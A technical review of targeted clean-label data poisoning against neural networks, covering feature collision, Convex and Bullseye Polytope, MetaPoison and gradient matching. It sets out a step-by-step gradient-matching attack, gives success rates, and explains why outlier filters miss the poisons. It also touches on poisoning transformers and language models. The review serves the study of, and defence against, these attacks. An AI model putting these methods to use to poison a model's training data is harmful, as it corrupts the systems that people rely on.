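If the target is a weighted average of the poisons, a linear classifier's score for the target is the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. An average of positive numbers is positive, so a classifier that puts every poison in the poison class must also put the target there. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the poison class's score and each other class's score. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target is not a weighted average of the poisons, some linear classifier separates it from all of them.

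The convex hull of the poisons is the set of all their weighted averages. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. For a single poison it is one point, so the guarantee applies only when the target's features exactly match the poison's.

A two-dimensional example shows why poisons that surround the target can work better than poisons that are close to it. Suppose the clean training data contains a dog at (0, 4) and two birds at (−2, −0.5) and (2, −0.5). The target is a bird at (0, 0), and the poison class is "dog". The victim chooses the line that separates the classes with the widest gap. In all three cases below, this line is horizontal and everything above it is classified as a dog.

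| Poisons labelled "dog" | Distance from target | Height of boundary | Prediction for target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.75 | Bird |
| One, at (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | Bird |
| Two, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) | 3 each | −0.25 | Dog |

The single poison is the closest training point to the target, but the attack fails because the boundary can pass between them. The two poisons are three times as far away, and the attack works because the target lies halfway between them. The two-poison attack doesn't depend on the widest-gap rule. For example, the tilted classifier $s(z)=z_2-0.05z_1+0.25$ also fits all the training points. It gives the poisons scores of 0.4 and 0.1, and the target gets their average, 0.25.

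In a real feature space, the guarantee almost never applies exactly. Five points span at most four dimensions, so in a space with hundreds of dimensions the target will usually lie slightly outside their convex hull. The classifier still assigns it the poison class if it is close enough to the hull and the poisons are far enough from the decision boundary. More points are close to a hull than to a single poison, so this method tolerates larger errors in predicting the victim's features.

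### Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

Zhu and colleagues designed the Convex Polytope attack for cases where the attacker can't see the victim's network. The attacker trains several substitute networks and searches for poisons whose convex hull is as close as possible to the target in all of these networks at once. The method minimises the squared distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons by adjusting both the poisons' pixels and the weights $c_j$, which may differ between networks.

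Zhu and colleagues compared Convex Polytope with feature collision on CIFAR-10, using 50 frog images as targets and "ship" as the poison class. They retrained the final layer of each victim network on 500 images, including five poisons. The attacker had 18 substitute networks with six architectures, trained on the same data as the victim networks. Six victims had these architectures with different weights, and two had architectures not found among the substitutes. Feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope came close to or exceeded 50% against most.

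The looser requirement also made the poisons harder to spot. Feature collision has to match hundreds or thousands of activations in every substitute network. It left visible outlines of the target, a fish, on pictures of hooks in one example, whereas the Convex Polytope poisons had no obvious pattern.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identifies a weakness in this method. Once the target reaches the edge of the convex hull, the distance is zero and the search stops moving it further in. A small difference between the substitute's features and the victim's can then put the target outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* fixes every weight at $1/k$, so the distance reaches zero only when the target is at the average position of the poisons.

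To check that the central position mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried fixed but unequal weights. Success rates were generally higher when the weights were more equal, especially against architectures that the attacker had not used. With five poisons and 800 rounds of optimisation, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%. The gain in speed was much larger. Bullseye Polytope doesn't have to search for the weights, so it prepared ten poisons in 7 minutes, compared with 603 minutes for Convex Polytope.

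Many attacks still failed, mainly because the victim's training data contained clean images of frogs close to the target. These kept the target, and often some of the poisons, in the frog class. With five poisons, the victims gave only about 84% of the poisons their labelled class, so often not every poison was on the right side. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 5% to 30% of the colour range increased the success rate only from 40.43% to 43.25%. Adding poisons helped more, probably because they could outnumber the clean frogs near the target.

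### Dependence on known and fixed features

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared the three attacks under the same rules. On CIFAR-10, the victim trained a final layer on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons whose pixels were changed by at most 8 levels. The attacker had one pretrained ResNet-18, and the victim used either that network or one with a different architecture. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the same poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights.

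| Attack | Same network | Same architecture, different weights | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 8.5% |

Bullseye Polytope's advantage almost disappears when the attacker doesn't know the victim's features, and knowing the architecture barely helps. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial against the known network but in only 10.5% against unknown ones. Convex Polytope did worse than feature collision on the known network, succeeding in 14% of trials compared with 49%, so surrounding the target is not always better than colliding with it.

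Substitute networks can partly make up for not knowing the victim's network, but in both Zhu's and Aghakhani's main tests, the substitutes were trained on the same data as the victim's network. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

Ordinary training practices can also make the features less predictable. Convex Polytope succeeded 88% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced its original conditions, but only 19% when training included random crops and flips. This is probably because the classifier learns from shifted and mirrored versions of the poisons, whose features differ from those the attacker computed.

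If the attacker does know the features, a large training set gives little protection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed the same benchmark but used 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and feature collision in 15–35%, depending on the limit on pixel changes. The final layer of a ResNet-18 receives only 512 activations, so the training set had far more examples than the layer is guaranteed to fit perfectly. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found no consistent effect of dataset size when they kept the poison budget at 1%.

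For the attack to keep working, the features must also stay the same afterward. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, the effect of feature collision gradually wears off if the victim later retrains the network's layers on new clean data.

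## What happens when every layer is retrained?

When the victim trains every layer, the network can fit a poison by changing its features instead of moving the decision boundary. The poison then moves to the side of the boundary that matches its label, and a single poison that collides with the target in feature space can lose its effect. Attacks on fully trained networks still succeed, but mainly by moving the target through feature space.

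### Why a single colliding poison fails

Shafahi and colleagues tested full training on a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. This version has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, followed by three fully connected layers. They first trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images until it fitted them all. It then classified 74.5% of the test images correctly. Next, they added one poison and trained every layer for ten more epochs. The target was an aeroplane, and the poison was a frog whose pixels they had adjusted over 12,000 rounds to match the target's features.

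Before the extra training, the poison overlapped the target in feature space. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had barely rotated. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the poison exploited imperfections in the early layers' filters, which caused a slightly altered frog image to produce aeroplane-like features in the later layers. Because the poison was labelled "frog", training corrected those filters and separated the poison from the target.

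The formula for a single gradient step suggests why the target doesn't follow the poison. Let $w$ be the weights of the final layer and $v$ the weights of all the earlier layers, so that the output is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The inner product that determines how much a step on the poison $p$ affects the target $x^t$ then has two parts:

$$\big\langle \nabla f(x^t),\nabla f(p)\big\rangle \;=\; \phi(x^t)\cdot\phi(p)\;+\;\big\langle \nabla_v f(x^t),\nabla_v f(p)\big\rangle .$$

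In last-layer training, the poison affects the target only through $\phi(x^t)\cdot\phi(p)$, which a collision makes about as large as the poison's inner product with itself. Retraining every layer adds a second part to this effect. That part depends on activations throughout the network, and in the early layers a frog with a few altered pixels still differs from an aeroplane.

Suppose a training step on the poison raises the poison's score by 10 units, 1 through the final layer and 9 through the earlier layers. The same step raises the target's score by only 2 units, 1 through the final layer and 1 through the earlier layers. The two images' features start to separate, and steps on clean aeroplanes can push the target's score back down. The real proportions are unknown, but the earlier layers have many weights that can change. The small AlexNet has 102,400 weights in its second convolutional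 layer alone, compared with 1,920 in its final layer.

A similar effect occurs in backdoor attacks. According to *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), training moves every example labelled with a class, including mislabelled poisons, towards that class's average position in feature space.

Collisions also usually fail when training starts from random weights, since the attacker has no fixed feature space to work in. Huang and colleagues tried collision poisons in this setting and never succeeded at any budget. Geiping and colleagues used the collision objective within their own framework, with a 1% budget, and succeeded in 1.25% of attempts on ResNet-18. They succeeded in 52.5% of attempts with the same objective on a six-layer network. The higher rate may be because a shallower network has less capacity to separate poisons from the target, but that test also let the attacker change each pixel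 twice as much (32 levels instead of 16).

### Fifty poisons with a faint overlay

To keep the poisons and the target together during training, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target $x^t$ into each base image $b$:

$$b \;\leftarrow\; \gamma\,x^t+(1-\gamma)\,b .$$

The opacity $\gamma$ was usually 0.3, so the new base image was 30% target and 70% frog or dog. Each blended image was then optimised to collide with the target, as before.

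The effect of the overlay is harder to remove through retraining than that of a small pixel change that exploits one particular set of filters. A convolution is linear, so the first layer's response to the blended image, before any non-linear step, is exactly 30% of its response to the target plus 70% of its response to the original base image. This is true whatever values the filters take during training. The later layers are non-linear, so they can still learn to tell the images apart.

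A single blended poison was not enough, so Shafahi and colleagues used many, each made from a different base image. To resist them, the network has to separate every poison from the target while keeping the target in its own class. They argue that a network of moderate size can't find features that do this when the base images are varied enough. The overlay is also the only content all the poisons share, so their gradients may reinforce each other on features of the target and partly cancel on everything else.

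Success rose with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attacks caused a bird to be classified as a dog. Each rate comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The rate was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplane targets with frog poisons. Lowering the opacity to 20% reduced success.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that an attack on one aeroplane image failed if they left out the overlay, left out the optimisation, or made all 50 poisons from the same base image. They compare the last case to adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels. Many altered versions of one frog image teach the network to ignore the alterations.

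These poisons are only loosely clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in such small images, but note that the frogs with aeroplanes blended in don't always look clean. Attacks on full training can succeed without an overlay. Huang and colleagues reproduced the setting with their own method, which optimises the poisons by simulating upcoming training steps, and reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons and no overlay.

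### A moving boundary or a moving target

In the successful attacks with 50 poisons, the final boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree, while the target moved out of its own class and into the poison class. Let $w_0$ and $\phi_0$ be the final weights and features before the poisoned training, and $w_1$ and $\phi_1$ those after it. Leaving aside the constant term, the change in the target's score is

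$$w_1\cdot\phi_1(x^t)-w_0\cdot\phi_0(x^t) \;=\; (w_1-w_0)\cdot\phi_1(x^t)\;+\;w_0\cdot\big(\phi_1(x^t)-\phi_0(x^t)\big).$$

The term with $w_1-w_0$ is the effect of the boundary's movement, and the term with $\phi_1-\phi_0$ is the effect of the target's movement. In last-layer training the features are frozen, so the boundary's movement accounts for the whole change. In the small AlexNet, the target's movement must account for nearly all of it, because turning a boundary that passes through the origin by half a degree can reclassify only points whose direction is within half a degree of the boundary.

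The two experiments differed in much more than the number of layers trained, however.

| | Last-layer training | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | Small AlexNet |
| Final layer starts from | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0000185 |
| Epochs | 100 | 10 |
| Poisons | 1 | 50 |
| Turn of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | A fraction of a degree |
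| Success rate | 100% | About 60% |

Pretrained weights, a learning rate about 540 times smaller and a tenth as many epochs all made the final layer less likely to rotate far. The experiment shows that a target can cross an almost stationary boundary, but not that full training generally leaves the boundary in place. The angle also doesn't measure any sideways shift caused by a change in the constant term.

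When training starts from random weights, there is no earlier boundary to compare with. Comparing the boundary angles of two separately trained networks would mean little, because their feature coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating all the features and the final weights together changes the coordinates without changing any predictions. For networks trained from scratch, the target's position relative to the two classes is a more useful measure.

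### The target's path through training and through the layers

Huang and colleagues drew pictures of feature space for several successful attacks, using nearly the same projection as Shafahi and colleagues. They flattened the space onto a plane that contains the line between the centres of the two classes and the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Because the plane contains that perpendicular direction, the pictures show correctly which side of the boundary each point is on. Flattening can shorten distances but never lengthen them. A visible gap between two points therefore rules out a collision, but points that appear to touch may still be well separated in other dimensions.

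Huang and colleagues show a pretrained network before and after further training on data with five poisons. Before this training, the poisons were not near the target, or even in the target's class. Afterwards, the target was on the poison class's side of the boundary. An attack can therefore succeed without a collision, even when the attacker knows the pretrained network.

Another series follows an attack with 50 poisons on a network trained from scratch. The network barely separated the two classes at first. It separated them as training continued, but the target moved steadily from its own class into the poison class over about 200 epochs. The poisons ended up in their own class, on the side nearest the target's class. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network can't separate the poisons from the target because they resemble it too closely.

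Huang and colleagues also followed the images through the five convolutional layers of a fully trained network. In the first four layers, the poisons lay in the region of the target's class. Both the poisons and the target moved to the poison class only in the fifth, where the poisons were still closer to the target's class than the centre of their own class was. They conclude that the poisons imitate high-level features of the target, such as object parts, more than low-level ones, such as edges and colours.

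That conclusion is uncertain. In the first layer the two classes overlap heavily, so we can learn little about a poison from its lying in the target class's region. Huang and colleagues also describe the poisons as similar to the target at every level, from edges and colour patches upwards. The pictures show where the target's shift becomes visible, which may not be where training caused it. A small change in the second layer could have no visible effect until the fifth. Only experiments that alter or replace individual layers can settle this.

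Another experiment gives stronger evidence that collision is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues altered images from the target's own class, without changing their labels, to push the target out of that class. With a 10% poison budget, the networks misclassified a target bird every time and a target aeroplane 95% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. If the poisons worked by lying close to the target, bird poisons labelled "bird" should have made the networks more likely to classify the target bird correctly.

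### Why feature-outlier filters miss the poisons

Many defences search for poisons in feature space. They rely on the assumption that a poison will lie unusually far from its own class or unusually close to another, as a feature-collision poison does in the network the attacker used to prepare it. Geiping and colleagues tested this assumption with their gradient-matched poisons, which imitate the target's effect on the weights instead of its features. In a victim network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4% poison budget, they measured each poison's distance from the centre of its class and from the target. The poisons were distributed like clean images and did not collide with the target.

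They then removed the images that an outlier filter ranked as most suspicious. Averaged over six sets of poisons, removing 500 images eliminated 248 poisons, compared with 200 expected from random removal. Removing 1,000 images eliminated 467, compared with 400 expected. The training set contained 2,000 poisons, so the filter left most of them in place.

The test was hard for the filter. If all 2,000 poisons belonged to a single CIFAR-10 class, as the expected numbers imply, they made up 40% of that class's 5,000 images and could have shifted the centre from which the filter measured distances.

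Han and colleagues found similar results with a quarter as many poisons. They tested Deep k-NN, a filter that removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. The filter detected only 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matched poisons, depending on the limit on pixel changes. It also detected only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons, so filters of this kind can fail even on attacks that use collisions.

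The attacks mostly failed after this filtering. The success rate of gradient matching fell from between 75% and 100% to between 5% and 10%, even though at least 440 poisons remained. The filter may have removed the most influential poisons, but the filtered and unfiltered networks probably also differed in some other way that could have weakened the attack. Test accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after the filter removed fewer than 250 of 50,000 images, whereas Ilyas and colleagues lost only 1.23 percentage points by removing 12,500 random images.

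Poisons that look ordinary in the victim's feature space can still share features that a different feature extractor detects. Han and colleagues trained a separate extractor on CIFAR-100 and gave their filter 20 images known to be clean and two known to be poisons. The filter compared every other image with these 22 and found at least 480 of the 500 gradient-matched poisons, but it also removed between 330 and 420 clean images. A victim who has not yet found any poisons can't use this method.

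*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) looks for poisons by their gradients instead. It reports that early in training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their class and towards the target's, which leaves them isolated. Han and colleagues tested the resulting filter, EPIC, against gradient matching. It removed about 40% of the training set but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. Even so, the attack succeeded only 5–10% of the time. The filter may have caught the few poisons that mattered most, but it also removed a large amount of clean data.

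The target's movement in feature space may be easier to see than the poisons'. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) pictures a successful gradient-matching attack in which the target moved a long way and the poisons clustered opposite it, without colliding. The paper also describes the decision boundary as changing to fit the target, so the nearly stationary boundary in the small AlexNet may not be typical. A defender who doesn't know which input is the target can't look for its movement directly.

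### Larger networks and transformers

The evidence that the target moves comes mostly from small convolutional networks and a handful of pictures, nearly all of successful attacks. No one appears to have published similar pictures of single-target, clean-label poisoning in a much larger network or a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. In the September 2026 version of their study, Xu and colleagues still used convolutional networks, running their main experiments on ResNet-18 and an additional TinyImageNet test on VGG-16.

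Studies of related attacks on transformers have examined the effects layer by layer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that the effect of one backdoor starts to appear around the fifth or sixth layer, with similar patterns across datasets. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued a language model's training on false statements, the model's internal support for the correct answers weakened mainly in the late layers. Both attacks change a model's behaviour much more broadly than single-target poisoning does, so single-target poisoning may not affect the layers in the same way.

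The closest parallel is an attack on tabular foundation models, which are transformers that read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one to five rows of the table with exact copies of the target row carrying the wrong label. The attacker must control the labels. The attack changes no weights, so the final part of the network, which turns features into a prediction, stays fixed.

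Alparslan tested two such models on 30 datasets. In one of them, TabICL, a single poison reversed an average of 53% of the predictions that had been correct. In those cases, as in the small AlexNet, the target moved into the wrong class while the classes themselves hardly moved. The average cosine similarity between the target's internal representation with and without the poison was 0.78, a turn of about 39 degrees, while the cosines for the average representations of the two classes were at least 0.998. Of the 25 unaltered rows nearest to the target, about one belonged to the wrong class before the attack and about 21 did afterwards.

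The other model, TabPFN, predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows, and a single poison reversed 65% of its correct predictions. In those cases the poison received only 31% of the vote on average, too little to win alone, but the vote share of genuine rows with the wrong label rose from about 11% to 45%. The poison therefore changed the prediction partly by increasing the weight of those existing rows. Alparslan measured these changes without intervening inside either model, so the measurements don't establish which change caused the wrong prediction.

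## How do poisons steer training towards the wrong answer?

When a victim trains every layer, a poison affects the target only through the gradients it contributes during training. A short calculation gives the effect of one training step on the adversarial loss. MetaPoison (Huang et al.) and gradient matching (Geiping et al.), both developed to attack networks trained from scratch, exploit this effect.

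### The effect of one training step

A gradient descent step moves the weights from $w$ to $w-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the adversarial loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w)\big\rangle .$$

For each weight, this multiplies the rate at which the adversarial loss rises with that weight by the distance the weight moves, and then adds up the results. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the step lowers the adversarial loss, even though the victim never computes it. (TracIn, a method for tracing predictions back to training examples, adds up the same inner product over the course of training.)

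The training gradient is the average of the gradients for each image in a batch, so each image contributes separately to the weight update. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the adversarial gradient is currently (3, −4). A batch contains nine clean images with an average gradient of (−0.1, 0.2) and one poison with a gradient of (2, −2).

- The clean images' average inner product with the adversarial gradient is 3 × (−0.1) + (−4) × 0.2 = −1.1.
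- The poison's is 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−2) = 14.
- For the whole batch, it is 0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 14 = 0.41.

With a step size of 0.1, the adversarial loss falls by about 0.041. If a tenth clean image like the others replaced the poison, the loss would rise by 0.11. The poison outweighs the nine clean images because its gradient is about 13 times as long as their average and points in almost the same direction as the adversarial gradient (cosine 0.99).

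Training batches contain few poisons. If 1% of the training images are poisons, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. If 0.05% are poisons, only about one batch in sixteen contains any. The poisons therefore have to outweigh both the clean images in their own batch and the training steps between poisoned batches.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* points out that a feature collision also aligns the poison's gradient with the adversarial gradient, but only for the last layer's weights.

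### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues find poisons by simulating a short stretch of the victim's training. They keep 24 networks, each trained for a different number of epochs. They train each network for two steps on data that includes the current poisons, then measure its adversarial loss. They average the losses, trace the derivative of the average back through the two steps to the poisons' pixels, and adjust the pixels to lower it. No pixel may shift by more than 8 levels, apart from a slight change of colour. After each adjustment, they train every network for one more epoch, and restart any network that reaches the end of its schedule from new random weights. They repeat this cycle 60 times.

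This search also favours aligned gradients. After a single simulated step, the adversarial loss is roughly its current value minus $\eta$ times the inner product. The current value doesn't depend on the poisons, so they can lower the result only by raising the inner product. Simulating a second step also captures how the poisons change later gradients. Huang and colleagues found that poisons prepared with one step were clearly weaker, that two to nine steps worked about equally well, and that twelve worked slightly better.

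The variety of networks mattered more. The success rate rose with the number of networks up to about 24, and restarting them from new random weights raised it from 51% to 60%.

With a 1% budget, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Even a single altered dog image occasionally worked against one network, ResNet20. With a 0.5% budget, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings from users.

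The poisons' effect builds up over many training steps. In a test with a 10% budget, Huang and colleagues measured the adversarial loss after two training steps while optimising the poisons. The loss fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off, never reaching zero, the point at which the networks would misclassify the target. Complete training on the same poisons did cause the misclassification. The poisons also kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds of optimisation, long after the two-step loss had stopped falling.

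The victim's own training shows the same gradual divergence. The clean and poisoned networks started with roughly the same adversarial loss and ended at about 12 and −6 respectively. The loss rose steadily during clean training as the networks learned to recognise birds, and fell steadily during training with 5% poisons.

If only the direction of the gradient matters, the poisons need not carry the label the attacker wants the target to receive. Huang and colleagues tested this by spreading poisons evenly over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a total budget of 10%. The networks gave the target bird the attacker's chosen label 40–50% of the time. It is hard to explain this result by the poisons' closeness to the target, because 90% of them carried a label other than the one the attacker chose.

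### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues optimise the alignment directly. If the poisons' average gradient equalled the adversarial gradient at all the weights that training passes through, each step on the poisons would have the same effect as a step on the mislabelled target. This is too much to ask, partly because the lengths of gradients vary greatly during training. They therefore match only the direction, by minimising

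$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,w)\;=\;1-\cos\!\Big(\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)\Big),$$

where $P$ is the number of poisons. The value is 0 when the directions coincide, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The attack has five steps:

1. Train or download a clean network and keep its weights fixed.
2. Compute the adversarial gradient at those weights.
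3. Choose images from the poison class and add small random changes to their pixels.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring the direction of the poisons' total gradient closer to that of the adversarial gradient, without exceeding the limit on pixel changes. Repeat this 250 times.
5. Run steps 3 and 4 from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the best alignment.

The calculation uses only the poisons and one set of weights, so it takes much less computation than simulating training. Geiping and colleagues prepared poisons for ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days.

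The alignment has to hold for the images that the network receives, and victims usually crop and flip their training images at random. When neither the attacker nor the victim did this, the attack succeeded every time. When only the victim did, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while optimising the poisons.

Matching only the direction of the two gradients worked better than matching the whole gradient. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the distance between the gradients instead of the angle, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%. Distance was the better measure only in very narrow networks.

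### When does alignment guarantee success?

Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about when training on aligned gradients lowers the adversarial loss. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between the training and adversarial gradients, and let $L$ be a limit on how quickly the adversarial gradient can change as the weights move. One step then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w)\;-\;\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\cos\gamma\;+\;\eta^2L\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|^2 .$$

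The second term on the right is the first-order effect, and the third allows for curvature. The adversarial loss is certain to fall if

$$\eta L\;<\;\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|} .$$

(This ratio follows the proof. The proposition as printed has it upside down.) This means any step lowers the adversarial loss if the gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and the step is short enough. In the two-weight example, if $L$ is 10, any step size below about 3.3 is short enough.

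The proposition also has a stronger conclusion, that the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero if, from some point on, the cosine never falls below a fixed positive number. The weights then approach a point where small changes no longer lower the adversarial loss. But the proof assumes that every step is about as long as the condition allows, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Aligned gradients don't guarantee misclassification, as a model with one weight shows. Its training loss is $w^2/2$, its adversarial loss is $\log(1+e^w)$, and training starts at $w=1$ with a step size of 0.1. Both gradients are positive throughout, so the alignment is perfect and both losses fall at every step. Training converges to $w=0$, where the training gradient is zero but the adversarial gradient is still 0.5. The probability of the poison class rises from 27% to only 50%. Whether the target crosses the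 boundary therefore depends on how far the weights move before training converges, as well as on alignment.

The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned. The attacker optimises alignment only at the weights of a finished clean network, but the victim starts from different random weights and passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues tested this assumption by training a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 and measuring the cosine between the adversarial gradient and each batch's gradient. The average cosine was positive in both networks during the first phase of training. It then stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the poison class.

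This is good evidence for the account, but it doesn't establish what the proposition requires, because each measurement is an average over an epoch and many individual steps may have pointed the other way. Geiping and colleagues say that the cosine's sign matters more than its size. The sign determines whether the adversarial loss rises or falls in a given step, but the total change also depends on the size of the cosine and the lengths of both gradients.

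A mislabelled copy of the target has a gradient equal to the adversarial gradient at any weights. A poison partly imitates such a copy, so its alignment can carry over to other weights. Poisons can imitate the copy more closely when the limit on pixel changes is looser. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time with a limit of 8 levels and 90% with a limit of 16, although the two figures come from different numbers of targets. With the limit of 8, the success rate rose from 25% after 40 epochs of training to 45% after 200, which fits an effect that builds up step by step.

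An attacker can also optimise alignment at several sets of weights at once. Using four ResNet-18 networks instead of one raised the success rate against new ResNet-18 networks from 45% to 55%, but the rate against VGG11 went from 8% to 7%. When Geiping and colleagues used two networks of each of three architectures, including VGG11, the rate against VGG11 rose to 35%. Poisons can thus stay aligned across different random starts, but often not across architectures unless the attacker has also optimised them on the victim's architecture.

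### Comparing objectives on networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with the feature-space attacks by changing only the quantity being optimised. They used the same images, crops and flips, with a 1% budget on CIFAR-10. MetaPoison ran in its own framework.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
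| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

On ResNet-18, the feature-space attacks almost never work. On the six-layer network, Bullseye Polytope comes within the margin of error of gradient matching. One explanation is that the last layer accounts for more of what a shallow network learns, so that matching features there aligns more of the total gradient. The looser pixel limit in the tests on the shallow network may also have contributed. (MetaPoison used a limit of 16 levels on both networks, because it did worse with 32.)

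The rates are also imprecise. Each comes from ten targets and eight victim networks per target, with standard errors of up to 13 percentage points. An error of that size is small compared with the gap between 90% and 3.75%, but it exceeds the gap between 86.25% and 78.75%.

The 80% success rate on ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, comes from even fewer trials. Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim network per target, so with their usual ten targets, 80% means eight successes. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, with a 0.1% budget and a limit of 32 levels, the model assigned the target to the poison class in one of five training runs. In all five, the poison class was among the model's five most likely labels.

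### Matching length as well as direction

According to the one-step formula, a longer gradient has a larger effect. Clean-label poisons tend to have short gradients, because the network already classifies them correctly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, argue that poisons optimised only for direction may have gradients too short to outweigh those of the clean data. They minimise the product of the cosine distance that Geiping and colleagues use and the squared distance between the two gradients.

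Their proof covers a single step and leaves out curvature. Suppose two sets of poisons have gradients that point in the same direction, at a cosine of $c$ to the target's gradient, but one set's gradient is longer. The set with the longer gradient then lowers the target's adversarial loss more. It also does this for every other input whose gradient differs from the target's by less than $c$ times the length of the target's gradient. The effect on other inputs matters when the target is a physical object, because the object looks different in every photograph.

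Chen and colleagues tested this on cars photographed from about 100 angles each. They gave the attacker ten photographs of a car and measured success on the rest. Averaged over four architectures on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 63.7% with direction alone to 83.2% with the product. Much of the gain came from one small network, where the success rate rose from 30% to 76%. On ResNet-18 it rose from 82% to 90%.

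The gain is less certain in the standard setting, where the attacker has the exact target image. On the benchmark of 100 cases, the attack's success rate against ResNet-18 rose from 45% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using distance alone gave only 19%, so length seems to help only when the direction is already good.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the attacker's network several times on the poisons while optimising them, so that the gradients would match at weights closer to the victim's. This helped with the cars but lowered the success rate on the standard benchmark from 52% to 38%. They have no explanation for the drop. If a mismatch between the attacker's weights and the victim's were the main obstacle, retraining should have helped on the benchmark too.

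Gradient matching also works against networks that aren't purely convolutional. For the photographed cars, poisons that Chen and colleagues prepared on VGG11 succeeded 61% of the time against LeViT-384, which contains attention layers, and 41% of the time against Swin V2, a vision transformer.

### Which poisons do the work?

Geiping and colleagues' objective aligns the poisons' total gradient, so some poisons can contribute much more than others. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* describes a search through combinations of 500 poisons for the smallest subset that still makes an attack succeed. When the model was trained from scratch, this subset contained only 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images, and the attack failed without them. When only the last layer was trained, the subset contained about 90% of the poisons.

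The paper's explanation is that a small pixel change can rarely make an image's gradient match the target's across every weight of a deep network. It works only when the loss changes sharply near the base image. The gradient of a single layer is much shorter and easier to match, so most poisons succeed. Nobody can test every combination of 500 images, so the true minimum may be even smaller.

This fits a surprising result from MetaPoison. Huang and colleagues prepared 5,000 poisons together, then trained victims on only 500 of them. These worked slightly better than poisons prepared from the same 500 base images without the other 4,500. Evidently, the poisons don't need the complete set to work. If about 8% of them were effective in this attack too, the 500 would still have included around 40 effective ones.

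The effective poisons are not the images that the network fits worst. Removing the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training discarded mostly clean images and missed most of the effective poisons. EPIC, the filter that removes images with isolated gradients, worked much better in the paper's own tests. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

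### Gradient matching on text

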